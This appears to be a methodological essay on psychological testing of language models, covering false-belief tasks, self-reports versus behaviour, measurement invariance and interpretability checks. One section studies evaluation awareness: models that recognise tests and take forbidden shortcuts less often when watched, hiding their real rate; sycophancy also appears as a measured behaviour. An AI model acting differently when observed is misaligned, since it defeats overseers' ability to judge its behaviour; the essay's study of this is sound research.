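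The researchers read the model's probabilities for the two locations directly and converted them into the log-odds of the starting place, such as the box. The log-odds should be positive when the character was absent during the move and negative when the character saw it.

After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models showed a significant shift, all in the right direction. But a model can shift in the right direction and still answer badly. If its log-odds are 2.0 when the character is absent and 0.5 when the character is present, the box is the more probable answer both times, and the model gets half the answers wrong. The best models reached 74.5 per cent accuracy and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for the 613 people in the 2023 study. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The models came from older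 families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so these scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

New materials also stop being new once a researcher publishes them. The 2023 stories were public before developers trained some of the 41 models. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a program that picks fresh names, objects and places for each study. Where developers release their training data, researchers can also search it for the test items.

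Even with clean materials, the shift shows only that the models' answers depend on whether the character was there. The models may have learned from stories to associate an absent character with the old location. A better test would keep the character away but have a friend phone to say that the object is now in the basket. A model relying on that association would still tend to answer "box", while one tracking what the character knows would tend to answer "basket".

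### When a model recognises a test

People who guess what an experiment is about sometimes produce the result they think the experimenter wants. The psychologist Martin Orne called the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose demand characteristics. Language models can respond to such cues too. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario.

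Evaluation awareness can rise from one model to the next. Transformer, a news site, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in an evaluation much more often in its reasoning traces than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Because Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, its traces may understate how often it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

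If a model recognises some tests, the measured rate of a behaviour can differ from the rate in use. In an invented example, a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 per cent of runs when it treats the task as real work, and in 1 per cent when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, the rate in use is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 per cent, more than three times as high.

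A model's recognition that it is being tested can also distort a shift. Suppose a researcher tests whether a promised reward encourages the shortcut, but the promise makes the scenario look artificial. The model now recognises the test 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the shortcut rate falls from 8.2 to 4.6 per cent. The promise only made the test easier to recognise, but it looks as if the reward made the model more honest.

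Several designs reduce the problem:

- **Use real material.** A researcher can take genuine past requests and change only the detail under study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related approach, which forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with the company's own traffic from Codex, its coding agent.
- **Hide the comparison.** If each conversation contains one condition, the model can't see what differs between them. Asking a model in a separate conversation to guess the study's aim, as *The PIMMUR Principles* does, shows whether a single condition already gives it away.
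- **Measure recognition in each condition.** Coders can count the traces that mention a test. If the counts are equal, awareness is a less likely explanation, though traces may leave it out.
- **Vary it deliberately.** Half the prompts in each condition can state that the task is an evaluation. If the manipulation has the same effect with and without the statement, recognition probably doesn't explain the shift.

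Discarding every run that mentions a test is a poor solution. If the reward causes more runs to mention a test, the remaining runs in the two conditions are no longer comparable. The model may also have recognised the test in some of the remaining runs without writing it down. A related point in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card is that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

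### Self-reports and behaviour

Even when a model takes the task at face value, its answers may not measure the intended trait or ability. A personality questionnaire collects self-descriptions, which in people have some connection with behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' self-descriptions are also connected with their behaviour.

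Six small models first answered a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, both before and after instruction tuning. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their scores varied less on five of the six traits. The traits were related much as they are in people, with self-regulation rising with conscientiousness and falling with neuroticism. Judging by the questionnaires alone, tuning had given the models coherent personalities.

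Han and colleagues then gave 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four tasks that yielded five measures of behaviour:

| Task | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|
| Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards win points and bad ones lose them | Risk-taking |
| Match names from two social groups with good or bad attributes | Stereotyping |
| Answer factual questions, state a confidence, then state it again on review | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether it stays the same |
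| Judge a moral dilemma, then judge it again after a user disagrees | Sycophancy |

Human research suggests how most traits should relate to these behaviours. People with more self-regulation, for example, take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement with the human direction was between 43 and 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, the only model that clearly beat chance.

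In a further experiment, the researchers assigned personas to models and tested how well a model's scores revealed its persona. With the other traits held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52 (e^3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (e^0.03). Two other ways of writing the persona gave similar results for self-reported agreeableness but inconsistent ones for sycophancy. A self-regulation persona also raised self-reported self-regulation without detectably changing risk-taking.

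The first result is weaker than it looks. The figures for individual models compare runs of the same model, which differ because of the system prompt, the temperature and chance, whereas human studies compare different people. If one person took a questionnaire 27 times in a month, the small changes in their scores would probably predict little about their behaviour either.

The persona experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the personas changed the self-reports a lot. But it covered only two behaviours, and agreeableness is only one of many influences on whether people conform. Serapio-García and colleagues did find that personas carried over from questionnaires to social media posts. The two findings are compatible, because writing a post in character is more like filling in a questionnaire in character than like deciding how many cards to turn over. The gap between self-reports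 and behaviour may be smaller now, since Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models and their larger models did better. Until someone shows that it is, a shift in a questionnaire score is evidence about how a model describes itself, and claims about how it behaves need a behavioural task.

### The case against human tests

Löhn and colleagues took seven requirements from the professional standards for psychological testing. A test should be reliable, valid for its intended use, suited to the model's input and output format, and absent from the training data. It should also be valid for every model compared and in every language used, and the procedure should be transparent. None of the 25 studies met all seven requirements. Ten compared several models, but only one of those thoroughly checked that the test worked for each. Only two were fully transparent, mostly because the others used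 commercial models that the provider could change or withdraw.

Better studies could correct these faults, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the practice itself. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose a test's items and scoring by studying how a particular population answers, and the meaning of a score depends on that work.

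The technical form of the objection concerns measurement invariance, which means that people or models with the same level of a trait answer an item in the same way whatever group they belong to. A simple model of an answer is:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the answer to an item, ξ is the level of the trait, and ε is noise. The intercept α is the average answer at an average level of the trait. The loading λ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit.

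Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intercept α is 3 and the loading λ is 0.6 in people, while α is 4 and λ is 0.2 in language models, with the trait measured in standard deviations. An answer of 4 then indicates a person 1.67 standard deviations above average, but an average model. Comparing two conditions cancels out the intercept but not the loading, so a shift of 0.2 points corresponds to a third of a standard deviation in people and a whole one in models. Shifts in people and models can therefore be compared as changes in the trait only if the loadings are equal, which psychologists call metric invariance.

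Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a questionnaire item about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 per cent (0.60²) of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6 per cent. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

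This example has the same limitation as Han and colleagues' analysis of single models. One hundred runs of GPT-4 are repeated measurements of one system, while the 470 people differ from one another. So the loadings might differ between GPT-4 and people even if the questionnaire measured differences between models well. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. A better test would compare many models with many people, although they note that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals.

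Apart from these loadings, they point out that human averages on the Big Five tend to be near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 out of 5 in one sample. As with the reversed rating scales, a model that always picks the same answer will also average near the middle if half the items are reverse-scored, so an average that looks human is weak evidence of a personality.

### Adapted tests, tasks and predictions

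One reply is to adapt the test. In 2023 Fischer and colleagues studied the values in ChatGPT's answers by counting words from a dictionary of values instead of using the original rating scale, and checked the new scoring extensively. Löhn and colleagues accept such changes if researchers validate the adapted test, but this validation makes adapting a test nearly as much work as writing a new one.

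Another approach, which Hagendorff and his co-authors recommend in the 2024 version of *Machine Psychology*, is to replace self-reports with behavioural tasks. The researcher designs a task on which models with and without the construct should behave differently, then adds controls for other explanations of the behaviour. This avoids relying on the model's description of itself, but a task can also measure the wrong thing. In Lin's example, a gambling task is meant to measure risk aversion, but the model simply calculates expected values.

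The most useful test is whether the score predicts new behaviour. If a questionnaire predicted which models would give in to pressure from users, it would be useful even if the trait it measured had no human counterpart. But the score has to improve on simpler predictors. Sühr and colleagues note that scores on many benchmarks may be correlated because they all reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data. If size alone explains 40 per cent of the variation in a behaviour between models, and adding the questionnaire score raises this to 41 per cent, the score adds almost nothing, however strongly it correlates with the behaviour by itself. The researcher should test this on models that were not used to develop the score.

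Sühr and colleagues would rather start again and define traits by how language models differ. Some human traits, such as anxiety, might be meaningless for models, which might instead need traits that don't apply to people. They offer a procedure for developing such tests but no finished test. Kriegmair and Wulff's measure of how a model's word ratings differ from other models' could be a starting point, if those differences predict anything else.

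Much of this objection no longer applies when a claim is limited to the change in score. A researcher can report that a story raised the model's score on an anxiety questionnaire by ten points without assuming that the model has a trait or comparing it with people. To claim that the story made the model anxious, the researcher would need to define what anxiety means for a model and give evidence that the questionnaire measures it.

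### The dispute over psychological terms

Hagendorff and his co-authors defend using words such as "intuition" and "personality" for language models by borrowing ethnography's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a model covers only its internal activity, such as which parts of the network respond to an input. A thick description adds psychological terms to explain patterns that are hard to understand from the thin one. They point out that we describe people in the same way, since a word such as "belief" doesn't correspond to a known set of neurons either.

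Critics reply that psychological terms imply human mechanisms. A model may give the same answer that a psychological process would produce, but through a different process. Lin calls it mechanistic substitution when a researcher then credits the psychological process. Anxiety in people involves a persisting self, experience over time and a body that a threat can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have these. Sühr and colleagues add that human terms can encourage misplaced trust and could help companies blame a model for harm that the companies are responsible for.

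Both sides have a point, because some terms assume much more than others. "Sycophancy" can simply name a pattern of answers, which researchers can measure without knowing its cause, while "anxiety" usually implies more than a pattern. A thick description also has to explain something. Suppose a story raises a model's anxiety score and also makes the model more cautious with gambles and quicker to mention dangers in an unrelated text. The word "anxious" then connects several results and helps researchers look for new ones. If the story changes only the score, the word adds nothing to it.

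In 2023 Coda-Forno and colleagues found that prompts meant to induce anxiety also changed how models explored options and increased their biases. That makes "anxiety" a more useful description of those models, but the prompts could have caused all these changes without producing any state resembling human anxiety. Lin recommends using computational analogs, which keep the role a term plays in a theory without assuming the human mechanism. A researcher would then have to say which parts of the human concept the experiment tests.

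### Using a machine to study a human disorder

Some researchers want to go further and use language models to study mental disorders, or to try out psychological treatments before giving them to patients. In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber proposed three criteria for such claims:

1. **Cause.** Something changed in the machine, and its history caused the change. An identical copy that did not go through that history provides the comparison.
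2. **Alternatives.** Nothing other than a process shared with people explains the change.
3. **Correspondence.** The change matches one theory of the human process and not its rivals, in an experiment where the theories predict different results.

The second criterion is hardest to meet for a model trained on text, because that text describes how people respond to trauma and to relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber propose a test in which models from other developers read the materials and predict how a person and a language model would each score afterwards. If they correctly predict the size and direction of the change, the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text.

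Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the GPT-4 anxiety study. Three models from other developers correctly predicted that scores would rise after the trauma stories and fall after relaxation texts. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the explanation that the texts relieved an anxious state in the model. New runs on four models reproduced both changes, which shows that a result can replicate well without revealing its cause. Two results did not match the forecasts. The original study also found a fall after a vacuum-cleaner manual, its neutral control, but that fall did not reappear in the new runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after relaxation texts than any of the forecasts predicted, and Schulz and Scheuber suggest this larger fall as a starting point for studying the model's internals.

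A forecast can't assess a change that comes from further training, because no text in the prompt causes the change. One proposed alternative is a "told copy" of the model, which reads a description of the training, or the training examples, but doesn't go through the training. If the told copy behaves the same way as the trained model, reading about the training was enough to produce the change. A separate check must show that the copy can use such a description, since a small model may fail to.

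Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies. Most compared the machine with an unaffected copy, but none used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation from training text. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, without a conclusive result. Two language models coded the studies and gave the same classification for 41 of them, although this is no substitute for a check by people.

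The forecast is a severe test, because a machine with a process exactly like human anxiety would also give the answers everyone expects of an anxious person and so would not stand out. Schulz and Scheuber accept this and say that a successful forecast leaves the question open. They propose inducing states without describing them. In their experiment, two identical copies of a small language model took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control made no difference, this would happen about once in 65,000 experiments. However, they did not test a copy that was simply told it had control, and they class their own result as untested.

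### Replication across models and versions

Repeating an experiment on other models shows whether a shift is specific to one system, and can suggest where it comes from. Trott and colleagues could relate accuracy to size only because they had 41 models whose sizes were public. By comparing models before and after tuning, Han and colleagues linked the coherent self-descriptions to that stage of training. Neither comparison is possible with a single commercial model. The 2023 study that Trott and colleagues extended used one OpenAI model, which the company has since withdrawn.

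Counting the models that show a significant effect can mislead, just as counting wordings can. In the false-belief stories, some of the 27 models without a significant shift may have a real but smaller one. An analysis of all 41 models together found an average shift of 1.5 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.37.

Researchers need to take the same care with model versions. Lin notes that GPT-4 could behave quite differently in September than it had in March, under the same name. A researcher who suspects that a shift has faded should, where possible, run the old and new versions at the same time and compare the shifts directly. Suppose the shift is 15 points in the old version and 6 in the new one, each with a standard error of 3. The difference is 9 points, with a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 17. The effect has probably shrunk,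 but the data can't show whether it has almost halved or disappeared. Queen and Zou retested 50 findings and 22 had already expired, so anyone making a claim about "language models" should at least name the versions and the date.

Replicating a shift across models can't rule out an explanation that applies to all of them. The models learn from much of the same text, so if familiarity with a famous experiment produces a shift in one, it may well do so in the other 40. Using new materials or making a forecast would be more informative than testing another model.

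### What interpretability can confirm

Different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, in people as well as machines. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed the same fear response. A cleverer behavioural test revealed a difference between them. When the face appeared too briefly for people to see it consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock stopped responding.

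Sometimes no one finds a behavioural test that separates two explanations. Animals given inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks that they could have escaped. For decades psychologists thought the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. A rival theory held that passivity was the default and that animals with control learned to suppress it. Both theories fitted the behaviour. Amat and colleagues then took rats that could end their shocks and silenced the part of the brain thought to suppress passivity. A day later those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second theory predicted.

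Researchers with access to a model's weights can test whether a particular pattern of internal activity helps cause a shift. They suppress the pattern, keep the prompts the same, and measure the shift again. To rule out general damage, they also suppress an unrelated pattern of similar size and check that the model's other abilities are intact. If only the first intervention removes the shift, they have evidence that the pattern helps cause it. Completions alone can't provide this evidence. The same method could test whether evaluation awareness explains a shift, by suppressing the activity that accompanies recognition of a test, even if the model never mentions the test in its reasoning trace.

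Schulz and Scheuber apply this to compulsive behaviour, using a model that keeps choosing an action after its reward has become worthless. The model may contain too little information about which action earns which reward, or the link from a cue to the action may be too strong. Silencing that link should restore sensible choices only if the link is the cause. The test requires a model in which researchers can separate the two components, which may not always be possible.

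An intervention can also reintroduce the problem it was meant to solve. Researchers often find the pattern for a state such as anxiety by comparing the model's activity on anxious and calm texts, so amplifying that pattern may make the model write as an anxious character it learned from such texts. A mechanism found with one set of prompts may also play no part with another, so researchers still have to repeat the intervention across new wordings and tasks.
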